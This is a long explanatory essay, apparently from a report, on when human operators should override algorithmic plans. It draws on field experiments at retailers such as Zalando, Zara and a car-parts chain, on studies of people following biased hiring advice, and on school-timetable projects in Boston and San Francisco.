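If she has an 80% chance of following each instruction, she has a 20% chance of staying on the usual route, a 64% chance of following both instructions, and a 16% chance of taking the bypass and turning left. The average is 0.20 × 60 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.16 × 120, or 63.2 minutes, which is worse than if the software had recommended nothing.

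| Chance of following each instruction | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 |
| 50% | 72.5 |
| 80% | 63.2 |
| 90% | 57.3 |
| 100% | 50.0 |

The software should recommend the faster route only if adherence is above about 86%. Otherwise it should recommend the usual route, even though that is ten minutes slower than the best one.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example has the same structure. In the version they plot, current practice is worth 0.50 and the optimal plan 0.55, but the optimal plan with 80% adherence is worth only 0.38. They also prove that for any adherence level between 0% and 100%, and any size of loss, there is some problem in which recommending the optimal plan does worse than current practice by at least that much. In the driver's case, if a wrong turn delayed her by a whole day, even 99% adherence would be too low.

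Partial adherence can also help. If the left turn after the bypass leads to a shortcut that isn't on the software's map and cuts the whole journey to 30 minutes, 80% adherence gives an average of 48.8 minutes. That is faster than both the usual route and the recommended one, which can happen only when neither was the best available.

This model's main weakness as an account of overrides is that the operator's departures do not depend on what she knows. It covers operators who deviate at random, and even those who deviate in the most damaging way, but not the driver who turns left because she has heard that the road to the right is flooded. It is more useful to software designers, who can measure adherence before deciding what to recommend. At Alibaba, Sun and colleagues changed the recommended box for orders where workers were more than 50% likely to overrule the software. Non-adherence fell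 by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Pressing workers to comply is riskier, since an operator who fears blame may comply even when she knows better.

### Letting the manager forecast and the system order

A company can also divide the work so that the manager supplies what she knows and the software does the arithmetic. In the strawberry example, the arithmetic follows a standard rule, which Liu, Letchford and Svetunkov (2022) write as

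x* = F⁻¹(τ), with τ = cᵤ ÷ (cₒ + cᵤ)

Here cᵤ is the cost of ordering one unit too few, cₒ is the cost of ordering one too many, and F gives the chance that demand is no higher than a given amount. With costs of £2 and £1, τ is two-thirds, as before. To apply the rule, the software needs a whole distribution of demand, but a manager who has seen the posters can usually give only one number.

*Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms* (Flicker, 2025) proposes a method called FIND (Forecast to Individualized Normative Distribution), which uses a manager's past forecasts to turn her current forecast into a distribution of demand. Suppose the manager forecasts 150 punnets for the Saturday of the fair. When she has forecast about 150 in the past, the shop has sold 140 on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If demand follows a bell curve, the system should order 140 + 0.43 × 15, or about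 146 punnets, which rounds to 12 trays. The bell curve simplifies the calculation, but Flicker's model accepts any distribution of demand.

When the manager raised the forecast to 150, the system ordered 14 trays. It used her figure without adjusting it and kept its usual standard deviation of 30. With FIND, the order reflects that she tends to guess high and that her forecasts are more precise than the system's.

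Flicker tested FIND in eight experiments. According to the grant summary on Grantome, participants in this line of research receive a noisy signal about upcoming demand, which stands in for a manager's insight. FIND did better than every other way of ordering that Flicker considered, over a broad range of conditions. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in the journal Management Science explains that the alternatives included orders that people placed directly and orders from algorithms. In the last four experiments, participants received their signals as images, colours and tones instead of numbers, and the method worked equally well. This matters because a manager's insight often comes from something like seeing a busy car park, which is hard to enter into a database.

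In theory, the division of labour should make no difference, because Rekik and colleagues show that adjusting an order is mathematically equivalent to computing a new one from an updated estimate of demand. FIND's advantage over direct orders must therefore come from people's mistakes in the adjustment, and should shrink if people learn to avoid those mistakes. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* reports a recent study by Deck, which found that experience reduces the tendency to order too close to the average, although researchers had long thought that the mistake persisted.

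The method also needs a record of past forecasts. A new manager has none, and an experienced one may never have forecast sales during a road closure, so her record on ordinary Saturdays may be a poor guide to how far to trust her forecast for the closure. Managers can also learn to offset the software's adjustments. One who wants full shelves and notices that the software subtracts 10 punnets from her forecasts can start adding 10.

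FIND improves only the forecast. The grant summary mentions an arrangement in which the software makes the final decision, and a manager there could not correct an error outside the forecast. If someone at head office enters the cost of a wasted punnet as 10p instead of £1, the shop will order far too many strawberries however good the manager's forecast is, unless she can change the order itself.

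## Field evidence on whether overrides pay

A company can test whether its managers' overrides raise profits by blocking some of them at random, letting the rest through and comparing the profits. This is better than comparing the products managers changed with the ones they left alone, because managers tend to change the difficult cases, which may do badly whoever makes the decision. Researchers have run randomized tests of this kind in car-parts retailing and at the online fashion retailer Zalando.

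### Two experiments with car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose software chose products to remove from particular stores. The merchants responsible for those products could overrule the software and keep them on the shelves. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of those stores and let the merchants decide in the other 85%. The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

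The overrides did raise profit for products in their growth stage, but they lowered it for mature and declining ones. This may be because merchants can add more to the sales records when a product is new. For example, few cars of a recent model have needed repairs so far, so software that relies on past sales will tend to remove a part for that model. A merchant who knows how many of the cars are on the road can expect demand to grow. If a part has sold at a steady rate for ten years, the merchant has little to add.

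Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found the opposite on average. At an American chain of spare-parts stores, merchants could change the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to plan the stock. Letting them do so raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation. The experiment covered 17,476 products, 96 suppliers and 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix. Profit was also lower under full automation in all seven checks that varied the method, such as by assuming a different cost of holding stock or limiting the influence of extreme profits.

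The two results may mean that merchants should change forecasts and leave the decisions to the software, and the laboratory work on FIND supports this reading. But the experiments also differed in other ways. In the earlier one, merchants reviewed only removals, so they could overrule the software only by keeping stock. In the later one, they could raise or lower a forecast, and the plans added products to stores as well as removing them.

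The mix of products also doesn't show whether changing inputs is better than changing outputs. In the later experiment, as in the earlier one, growth products gained most from the merchants' judgement, but they made up only 3% of the range. Established, high-profit products gained too, whereas mature and declining products had lost in the earlier experiment. To test the difference, a retailer would have to randomly assign some merchants to edit the forecast and others to edit the order. Neither experiment did this, so the advantage of input adjustments is plausible but unproven.

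### When a changed forecast is a better one

The web appendix also works out when a merchant's change makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and let η be the amount the merchant adds. The new error is ε + η, and its variance is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The merchants' changes always add some noise of their own, which is the term var(η). To make up for it, the changes have to run against the software's errors strongly enough:

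cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

The one-half arises because an adjustment can overshoot. If a forecast is 10 units too high, a cut of 5 halves the error. A cut of 20 leaves the forecast 10 units too low, so the error is as large as before, and any larger cut increases it. A merchant can therefore have correct information, move the forecast in the right direction and still make it less accurate.

In the experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance, which counts twice, was −2,065, so the variance fell by 1,768. The average change was only 0.32, so the reduction came from the merchants' knowledge of individual products rather than from raising or lowering every forecast by the same amount, which the software could have learned to do without them.

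Better forecasts and higher profits did not always go together, however. The merchants' changes raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found no clear difference in how much the changes improved the forecasts. A measure of forecast error can be the same for ten missing light bulbs as for ten missing alternators, though the alternators cost the store far more in lost profit. A company that judges its planners only by forecast accuracy may encourage them to work on the wrong products.

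### Zalando's blocked discounts

Zalando's pricing software sets default prices. Each week it forecasts demand for every product in each country at 15 discount levels. It then chooses discounts between 0% and 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Constraints such as a cap on week-to-week price changes limit how strongly uncertain forecasts can affect prices.

Category managers, each responsible for part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then lower the price further, but they cannot raise it. They choose one discount for a product and apply it in every country. Pricing managers check that the overall level of discounts fits each country's business targets, but they approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) found that overrides accounted for about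 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

Zalando didn't want to risk losing good overrides in the first experiment, so the researchers needed a way to identify the bad ones in advance. The software has demand forecasts for both the manager's price and its own, so it can estimate the profit margin at each. Each override's score is the difference between the two estimates.

Suppose a coat costs the company €50 and has a list price of €100. The software sets a 20% discount and forecasts sales of 10 coats at €80, for a profit of €300. The manager wants a 40% discount, and at €60 the software forecasts sales of 18 coats, for a profit of €180. The override therefore has a forecast loss of €120. An override on another coat with a forecast loss of only €10 ranks much higher. The manager may know something about either coat that the forecast leaves out, but on the first coat that knowledge has to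 be worth more than €120 for the override to pay. An override can also have a higher forecast profit than the software's price, because the software is restricted by limits that managers can exceed.

The first experiment used only the lower half of this ranking and covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries over 15 days. The researchers sorted similar products into groups within each country and blocked the overrides in randomly chosen groups. Keeping similar products together matters because a shopper who finds one pair of boots at full price may buy a similar discounted pair instead. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their behaviour in response.

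The second experiment was much larger, covering about 650,000 products in eight countries over 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group. Managers had overridden the price in about 7% of product-country combinations. The table shows the effect of blocking on the products whose prices managers had tried to change.

| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
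|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half of the ranking | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all overrides | −39% | −38% | −13% |
| Second experiment: worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% |
| Second experiment: better half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% gain is so large partly because the profit on these products was small. When the researchers split the first sample in two, one part would have made a loss on average with the overrides in place. The second experiment also covered the worse half of the ranking, but the gain from blocking overrides there was only 11%, too small to distinguish from chance. The managers' discounts were smaller in the second experiment, since blocking them raised prices by around 14%, compared with 30% in the first. The first result therefore shows that bad overrides can be very costly, but it is an unreliable estimate of what Zalando would usually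 gain by blocking them.

The strongest evidence in favour of the managers comes from overrides in the better half of the ranking. Blocking these reduced profit by 32%, well outside the margin of error. Blocking all overrides reduced profit by an estimated 13%, but the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%. A complete ban would have cut Zalando's revenue on these products by more than a third, with no sign of a higher profit.

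### Right about one country, wrong about twelve

Uniform discounts help explain how a well-informed category manager can still lose money. Suppose a dress costs the retailer €40 and has a list price of €100, and the software sets a 10% discount in Sweden and Italy. The manager notices that the dress has gone out of fashion in Italy and raises the discount to 40%, which applies in both countries.

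| | Sales at 10% off | Profit | Sales at 40% off | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 20 | €1,000 | 100 | €2,000 |
| Sweden | 100 | €5,000 | 120 | €2,400 |

The manager is right about Italy, where profit doubles. But Swedish customers were already buying the dress at €90, and selling it to them for €60 costs the company €2,600. The override loses €1,600 overall. If she had changed the price only in Italy, profit would have risen by €1,000.

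Discounts varied more from country to country when Huelden and colleagues blocked overrides, which fits this explanation. They also suspect overconfidence, and their interviews with category managers indicated that some overrides come from distrust of software whose workings the managers cannot see. No managers in the experiments could set a separate discount for each country, so it is unknown how much of the damage came from uniformity. Zalando could test this by letting some managers set discounts by country.

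Blocking a discount leaves more clothes in the warehouse, and the company may have to sell them at a larger discount later or not at all. Two weeks of data can't show this, so both experiments may make blocking look better than it is over a whole season. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, though they published results that went against a simple case for more automation.

### Zara's habit of clearing the shelf

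At the Spanish fashion chain Zara, software recommends clearance prices and a manager for each country decides. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers' pay rose with the revenue they brought in, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines seven clearance campaigns from winter 2010 to winter 2013. In the first, managers followed 61% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% in franchise countries.

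The managers were more likely to set a lower price than the software recommended than a higher one. The median recommendation that winter was no markdown, while the median markdown the managers chose was about 20%. Before the software arrived, they had usually cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and many continued to do so. The chance that a manager would depart from the recommendation rose by about 0.9 percentage points for every extra week it would take to sell the remaining stock.

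Selling all the stock can reduce revenue, even though it feels like success. If a shop can sell 70 of its 100 shirts at €20 or all of them at €10, it takes in €1,400 at the higher price and €1,000 at the lower. The managers who preferred to sell everything were pursuing a different objective from the software's, although their pay depended on revenue. They did not need private information to make that choice.

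Workload had a less consistent effect. When managers of Zara's own shops had more prices to set within a group of products, they departed from the software more often, while franchise managers tended to follow it slightly more. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers may have been handing the harder work to the software, while managers of Zara's own shops, who worked alongside their colleagues at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove their worth. Neither explanation was tested.

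Zara tried to change the old habit by changing what managers saw on screen. In 2011 it began showing them how much revenue they had earned as a share of their opening stock's full-price value, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share among managers of Zara's own shops. The rise was about 15 points among those who had followed the software least. Both kinds of manager got the new screen at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment's.

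IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who departed from the software more often earned less revenue. This correlation may not be causal, because poor sales of the season's clothes in a country could both lower revenue and lead a worried manager to keep cutting prices. The pilot is better evidence that the software's prices were good, but it's impossible to tell from the Zara data which of the later overrides lost money.

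### Store orders and the age of a sales report

Store managers at the Liquor Control Board of Ontario, a chain owned by the provincial government, have a clear advantage over headquarters because they can see what sold yesterday. Headquarters bases its suggested orders on the previous week's sales. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (Aguirregabiria and Guiton, 2023) uses daily records from 634 stores between October 2011 and October 2013 to estimate what would happen if headquarters placed the orders itself.

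If headquarters took over ordering from store managers, ordering and storage costs would fall by 23% on average, largely because managers differ in how they judge those costs. The typical store would save only 3.7%, so a minority of stores accounts for much of the average. But headquarters would have less up-to-date information than the managers, which would cancel most of the benefit, and the chain's annual profit would rise by only 2%, or $34 million. These figures come from a model of the managers' behaviour, not an experiment. The model also implies that the managers' advantage depends on headquarters being slow to process sales data. If headquarters could process each day's sales overnight, there would be much less reason to leave ordering to the stores.

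Other overrides account for costs that the software leaves out. Suppose a manager moves Friday's delivery to Wednesday every week because nobody is free on Friday to unpack it. If the software ignores unpacking, these overrides will look unexplained in the log, even though they save the company money. Adding the missing cost to the software would remove the need for them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list several studies in which researchers found out why people departed from an algorithm and then improved the algorithm, including a 2010 study of ordering by van Donselaar and colleagues.

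A company can sometimes build a person's judgement into its software as well. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, as described by Huelden and colleagues, built an automated version of a business's salespeople from their past pricing decisions. In a field experiment, its recommendations increased profit. This can work only for judgement that follows a pattern in past decisions, so it helps little with a road closure that nobody has seen before.

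### Small changes, large changes and large mistakes

Research on demand forecasts suggests that the size of an override partly indicates its quality. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues in which overrides helped only when they were large. A likely reason is that a planner who has learned of a big promotion makes a big change, while one with no news may still nudge the figure up or down. But Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite Tan and Staats (2016), in which only small overrides helped, so a company can't rely on size alone.

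Large changes can also do the most damage. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) define a "big loss" as an adjustment that makes a forecast significantly less accurate than the statistical one. They link big losses to changes that go in the wrong direction or greatly overshoot, which are the two ways to fail the covariance test in the car-parts appendix. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles such as limiting their adjustments.

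All these results come from software older than the planning systems of 2026. The Zara and Ontario records end in 2013. The car-parts experiment was published in 2025 but is probably at least four years old, because submissions to its special issue closed in December 2022, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. Zalando's results date from March 2024 at the latest. Newer software may forecast better and receive data sooner, which would make many of these overrides less useful. It would still lack information that isn't in its data, such as the date of a school fair advertised only on posters.

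### Which overrides to let through

Zalando's ranking suggests a simple rule for a company that wants to accept some overrides and block others. The company can accept an override when the software forecasts little or no loss from it, and block those at the bottom of the ranking. The model that Hoberg, Imdahl and Schmidt trained at the commercial-vehicle maker does a similar job for orders.

However, Zalando's rule relies on the forecast that the manager disputes. If the operator expects demand of 40 instead of 100 because the road is closed, she cuts the order to 40. The software still expects demand of 100, so it forecasts a heavy loss of sales and the rule blocks her override. The more her news changes expected demand, the worse her override will score. Zalando's worst-ranked overrides did badly or made no clear difference on average, but the ranking cannot identify the few that might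 have been very valuable.

A company therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from the forecast. One kind is an inconsistency in the software's output. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment on loan applications by Wang and colleagues, in which people and an algorithm working together did better than either alone. The benefit increased when people overrode the algorithm in response to signs that its output was inconsistent. A planner could look for similar inconsistencies, such as a forecast that doubles for one shop but stays flat for its neighbour with no difference in price or weather. A colleague can check an inconsistency like this more easily than a hunch.

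The money at stake in a product is one guide to where people should spend their time. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele divided the car parts into ten groups by each product's total profit in the previous year. The merchants' adjustments to the top group produced 66% of the overall benefit, and their adjustments to the top two groups produced 97%. Adjustments to the third and fourth groups from the bottom reduced profit. The retailer could have kept nearly all the benefit by letting merchants adjust only a fifth of its products.

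The merchants did not concentrate their effort in this way. Among established products, they changed 82% of the forecasts in the more profitable half of the range and 79% in the less profitable half. Forecasts became more accurate in the more profitable half but showed no sign of improvement in the other. Changing forecasts at such similar rates resembles naive advice weighting, in which people adjust whether or not they know anything new. As the textbook chapter *Human judgment* points out, adjustments also take time and effort, so even a harmless change to a cheap part has a drawback.

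An override is therefore most likely to help when the product is new or its sales are growing, when a mistake would be expensive, and when the operator has specific news that the software hasn't received. The override should be limited to what that news affects. These tendencies come from a handful of retailers, and an override that meets every condition can still be wrong. Even so, they are more useful than the overall averages of −5.77% and +4.92%, which would lead one retailer to ban overrides and another to encourage them.

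### What counted as success

The main results of these studies concern profit, revenue, sales, forecast accuracy and how often people followed the software. The studies consider shoppers only as a source of demand. In Zalando's second experiment, blocking overrides raised the price of the affected products by around 14%, so customers either paid more or went without. Huelden and colleagues did not measure how this affected customers or report what happened to the clothes that stayed in the warehouse.

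Concern for fairness influenced how the researchers ran the experiments. They assigned groups of products, not customers, to treatment and control, because assigning customers would have meant charging people different prices for the same item on the same day, which they note most e-commerce companies consider unethical. But they treat different prices in different countries as a strength of the software, and the managers' uniform discounts as a weakness. Some customers would disagree if they learned that the same dress was much cheaper in a neighboring country.

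A project by Lian and colleagues in San Francisco's public schools came closer to weighing several aims at once. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, officials used software to explore thousands of near-optimal schedules for school start times. They compared transport costs with policy constraints and the preferences of the people affected. The schedule they chose saves $5 million a year and improved those people's satisfaction. But officials chose the schedule before it took effect, so the project did not test whether people should override a plan that is already running.

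If a Zalando category manager kept a discount the same in every country because she thought it fairer, the experiments would measure only how that choice affected the company's results. A large loss of profit would count as evidence that Zalando should have blocked her decision, whatever her reason.

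## Overriding a plan because it is unfair or harmful

An operator can accept the software's profit figures and still reject its plan. Suppose the regional planner with 300 trays of strawberries sees that the plan sends none to the village store, which asked for 6. A tray earns £24 in the city stores and £18 in the village, so sending 6 trays to the village costs the company £36. The planner accepts that figure but changes the plan because the village has no other shop and she thinks it wrong to leave its residents without any.

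Saturday's sales will show whether a manager was right to raise an order because of a school fair, but sales cannot show whether the planner was right to override the plan, since her override will appear as a £36 loss however good her reasons are.

A manager can make the same change to a plan because she expects a better result or because she thinks the plan is unfair or harmful. Suppose a roster has an employee closing the store at eleven on Saturday night and opening it at six on Sunday morning, and the manager gives the Sunday shift to someone else. She may expect tired staff to sell less, a prediction that can be tested against sales records. Or she may think nobody should have only seven hours between shifts, whatever the effect on sales. A log of the old and new rosters would be identical in both cases, so the manager has to write down her reason.

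The case for relying on operators to protect people from bad plans has three premises:

1. The operator can see the harm.
2. She judges correctly how serious it is and what would put it right.
3. Her changes do not bring in a bias of her own.

### What a single roster cannot show

Anyone who reads the roster can see the seven-hour gap, but other harms appear only when someone compares many decisions. *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), explains that indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. The test is the rule's effect across whole groups, and the treatment of any one person may look unremarkable.

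Suppose a retailer has 100 stores, each with equal numbers of employees from groups A and B. Each store has four late shifts a week, and the software gives three of them to group B. A store manager has little reason to worry, because if a coin toss decided each shift, group B would get at least three of the four in 31% of weeks. Head office, which can see every store's roster, would find that group B has 300 of the 400 late shifts. Coin tosses would give it about 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so chance can't explain the difference.

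The software can produce this result without using group membership. It might give late shifts to the newest employees, most of whom might come from group B. A store manager who counted late shifts for several months could notice the pattern, but only if she thought to count them by group.

Seeing only part of a fair plan can also make it look unfair. In a week when the depot can supply only two-thirds of what the stores want, a manager who asked for 12 trays and got 8 may feel cheated, although every other store's order was also cut by a third. If she takes 4 more trays, another store will get 4 fewer, and she won't see which one.

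### Judging the harm

An operator who does see a gap between groups may still correct it in the wrong direction. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical public programme that pays for people on low incomes to travel to court. Suppose it has £2,000, and a ride costs £10 for group A and £20 for group B, whose members live further away. Giving each group about 67 rides costs £667 for A and £1,333 for B. An official who looks only at the budget will see B getting twice as much money. If she evens out the spending, A gets 100 rides and B gets 50, and more people from B miss their hearings and face penalties. The paper proposes finding out which outcomes the people concerned prefer and allocating the money to match.

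There is also disagreement about what makes an operator's judgement correct. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a strategic decision-maker, who chooses the algorithm and the values it should serve, from practical decision-makers, who review its recommendations one by one. Its example is a public employment service whose software recommends which job seekers should get support such as training. The paper measures success by the strategic decision-maker's values, and contrasts this with Green and Chen (2019), who assume that some decisions are ethically correct and study whether people working with an algorithm reach them.

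The difference matters when an operator thinks the organisation's values are wrong. If the organisation sets the standard, her override is an error by definition, but on Green and Chen's assumption she may be right. Her case for overriding a plan that harms small stores, for example, is stronger if the organisation never considered the problem than if it discussed those stores and decided not to protect them.

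Operators who share the organisation's aims can still undermine them if each sees only part of the plan. Suppose the employment service has 100 training places and wants half to go to women. The software offers women 40 of the 50 places in the northern office and 10 of the 50 in the southern office, where fewer women are looking for work. The southern caseworker sees only her own list and moves 15 places from men to women to make it even. Women now get 65 of the 100 places. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that reviewers responsible for different groups have to coordinate, or they may work against the goal for the whole population.

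Limiting the number of overrides does not remove the problem. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even if reviewers may change only a small fraction of recommendations, there are cases in which an organisation that ignores their behaviour picks the wrong algorithm. One cautious remedy is to choose the algorithm A* with the best result after the most damaging overrides that reviewers could make:

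A* = the algorithm A that maximises min F(π), taken over every policy π that reviewers could produce from A

F is a score that combines the main objective with weighted social goals. Suppose one algorithm scores 90 if reviewers don't intervene but could fall to 60 if they do, while another scores 85 and could fall to 75. The rule selects the second because its worst-case score is higher. An organisation that knows how its reviewers behave can often do better than by following this rule.

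### Experiments with discriminatory advice

The main experiments on whether people correct discriminatory advice come from hiring and lending, not from planning. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for their study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

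They first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The sums represented performance at work, and the repayments represented reliability as a borrower.

The researchers then trained software to predict both results. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%.

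Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from the fair version, advice from the generic version, or none. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned people who got the generic advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, people followed the generic advice as closely as the fair advice. People without advice tended to favour women. The fair advice removed this bias, while the generic advice turned it into a bias against women. The generic advice also led people to discriminate against Italian applicants. The fair advice did not reduce bias by nationality.

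This result is worse for human oversight than a failure to notice discrimination would be, because the researchers had pointed out the discrimination to participants. Participants also often went against the software's advice. Even when the two applicants' grades differed by two points, they chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. So people can reject a large share of a system's recommendations and still make decisions biased in the same direction.

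German participants also tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian participants preferred Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with either kind of advice as with none. One of the researchers' concerns was that the fair software would help people discriminate more precisely. It did not, but it did not stop them from acting on their prejudices either.

The payments may explain part of the result, because they rewarded picking a strong performer and did not reward fairness. The generic advice was also more accurate, so a participant who cared mainly about money had a reason to prefer it. Many store managers with a sales bonus are in a similar position. But a manager knows the people on her roster, which could make her more careful or more partial than someone choosing between two anonymous profiles.

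The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also thought they were better than software at judging an applicant's circumstances, though they had little feedback to check this against.

Other studies of hiring and public services report similar results. In a University of Washington experiment, people saw simulated AI recommendations before choosing three of five candidates to interview, and their choices reflected the bias in the recommendations, according to Human Resources Director's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the Joint Research Centre's longer report (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), cites research by Selten and colleagues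 in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their own professional judgement. It also cites a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes relied less on a gender-biased system. That suggests training might help, but it also means a reviewer without this awareness offers little protection.

People can also be less fair than software. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Human–Algorithmic Bias*, found that people who assessed applications for very small loans favoured women, partly from preference and partly from mistaken beliefs. In simulations, removing either source of bias made lending fairer and more profitable. Software trained on these people's decisions was less biased than they were, even without a correction for fairness. In a setting closer to operational planning, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that workers who collected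 goods in an Alibaba warehouse thought an algorithm assigned their work more fairly than a person did. The study does not show whether the algorithm actually shared the work more evenly.

### Boston's withdrawn timetable

Boston's school buses make several trips each morning, so schools have to start at different times. Goodman, writing in The Regulatory Review, explains that wealthier and whiter schools had benefited from later starts, while poorer and minority households more often had early ones. Officials drew up the old timetable without an optimising algorithm, so human planning had not protected these families. According to Education Week (2019), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that school bus systems elsewhere often favoured wealthier areas too.

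In 2017 some of these researchers designed a new timetable for Boston's schools. It would have let more high-school students start after 8 a.m., sent fewer young children home after 4 p.m., shared the popular start times more equally and saved up to $15 million a year. The school committee approved it unanimously. Parents, community groups and city councillors objected so strongly that the district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote, according to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school. The critics included representatives of the disadvantaged groups the designers had meant to help.

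A parent whose child's school would start an hour earlier could see what her own family would lose but not what other families would gain, so some objections came from people with only a partial view, like the manager who got 8 trays. But the protesters had also noticed a harm that the plan gave too little weight. Officials had considered keeping changes to a minimum as a goal, but gave priority to other goals. Yet the district acknowledged in its equity statement that change might be especially hard for families on lower incomes, who had arranged work and childcare around the old times.

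Goodman asks whether equity here means sharing the early starts equally or sharing the disruption equally. These goals can conflict completely. If no school changes its start time, the disruption is equal because there is none, but the start times remain as unequal as before. The committee could, for example, have phased in the plan, accepting some years of unequal start times to allow more time to adjust.

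Boston's families had no way to explore such a compromise. Goodman reports that officials consulted the public about its priorities in the abstract, but gave people almost no contact with the model and no chance to adjust it. After protests, the district withdrew the entire timetable, which avoided the disruption but also gave up the savings and kept the old inequality.

The district did keep the new bus routes, which took 50 buses off the road. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) describes how staff ran the algorithm each summer and then changed routes by hand during the year. Eger, a district official, told the magazine that a related algorithm now let them see the "cost and equity effects" of a policy change and how many students it would affect. Such a tool would have helped the people arguing about start times in 2017.

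### Thousands of timetables in San Francisco

Arthur Delarue, who had worked on the Boston project as a doctoral student, got another chance in December 2020. San Francisco's school district had to comply with a California law that set earliest start times for middle and high schools. Before the pandemic, its schools opened at as many as 18 different times.

Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin simplified the calculation of transport costs, so the software could produce a good timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. UVA Darden reports that the team narrowed more than a septillion possible timetables to a few thousand reasonable ones. District officials explored these timetables in an online spreadsheet, where they ticked boxes to add requirements and saw the best remaining options.

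In Boston, by contrast, officials had to take each new question back to the researchers. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Lian and Martin, models the officials and researchers as two teams that slow each other down when each has to wait for the other's work. In this model, making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster. The algorithm's speed therefore mattered mainly because officials could try an idea on their own.

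The district chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, and assigned each of its 133 schools to one of them. Many neighbouring elementary schools now finished at the same time, which allowed their teachers to train together. Officials could add this requirement for reasons unrelated to buses and check that transport stayed affordable.

Seeing a concrete plan can also change what people ask for. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) tests chat-based AI agents on the same kind of timetable. In one conversation, a parent wants a school to start at 7:50 but accepts 8:40 after learning that 7:50 would mean larger changes for other schools. This example illustrates how such a tool might work, but it isn't evidence that most parents would compromise so easily.

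INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of elementary-school families and staff approved of the new times in a survey a year after the change. A student poster, *Surprise?* (2023), gives average satisfaction among San Francisco families as 3.26 on a five-point scale on which 3 is neutral. The average was 3.41 for Asian families and 3.24 for white families, but 2.98 for African American families. These figures do not show why satisfaction differed. Some groups' schools may have moved to less convenient times, or their families may have had less flexibility at work. Finding out would require comparing the changes school by school.

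San Francisco's success doesn't prove that better tools would have saved Boston's plan, because San Francisco had a legal deadline and its schools were teaching online when officials chose the new times. Delarue called this an opportunity to start with a clean slate. Boston was changing a timetable that families were using every day. The researchers who compare the two cities also designed the San Francisco system. Still, San Francisco officials could find and correct a problem in part of the plan without abandoning all of it.

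### Reviewing decisions or reviewing the plan

Critics of human oversight can conclude from these studies that an override button does little to make a plan fair if operators can't see patterns, follow biased advice even after a warning and add their own preferences. The button may even make matters worse, because a company that believes its operators will catch unfair decisions has less reason to fix the software. Gaudeul and colleagues argue that policymakers have too often assumed that human oversight will counteract bias in AI, and they recommend moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that monitors outcomes.

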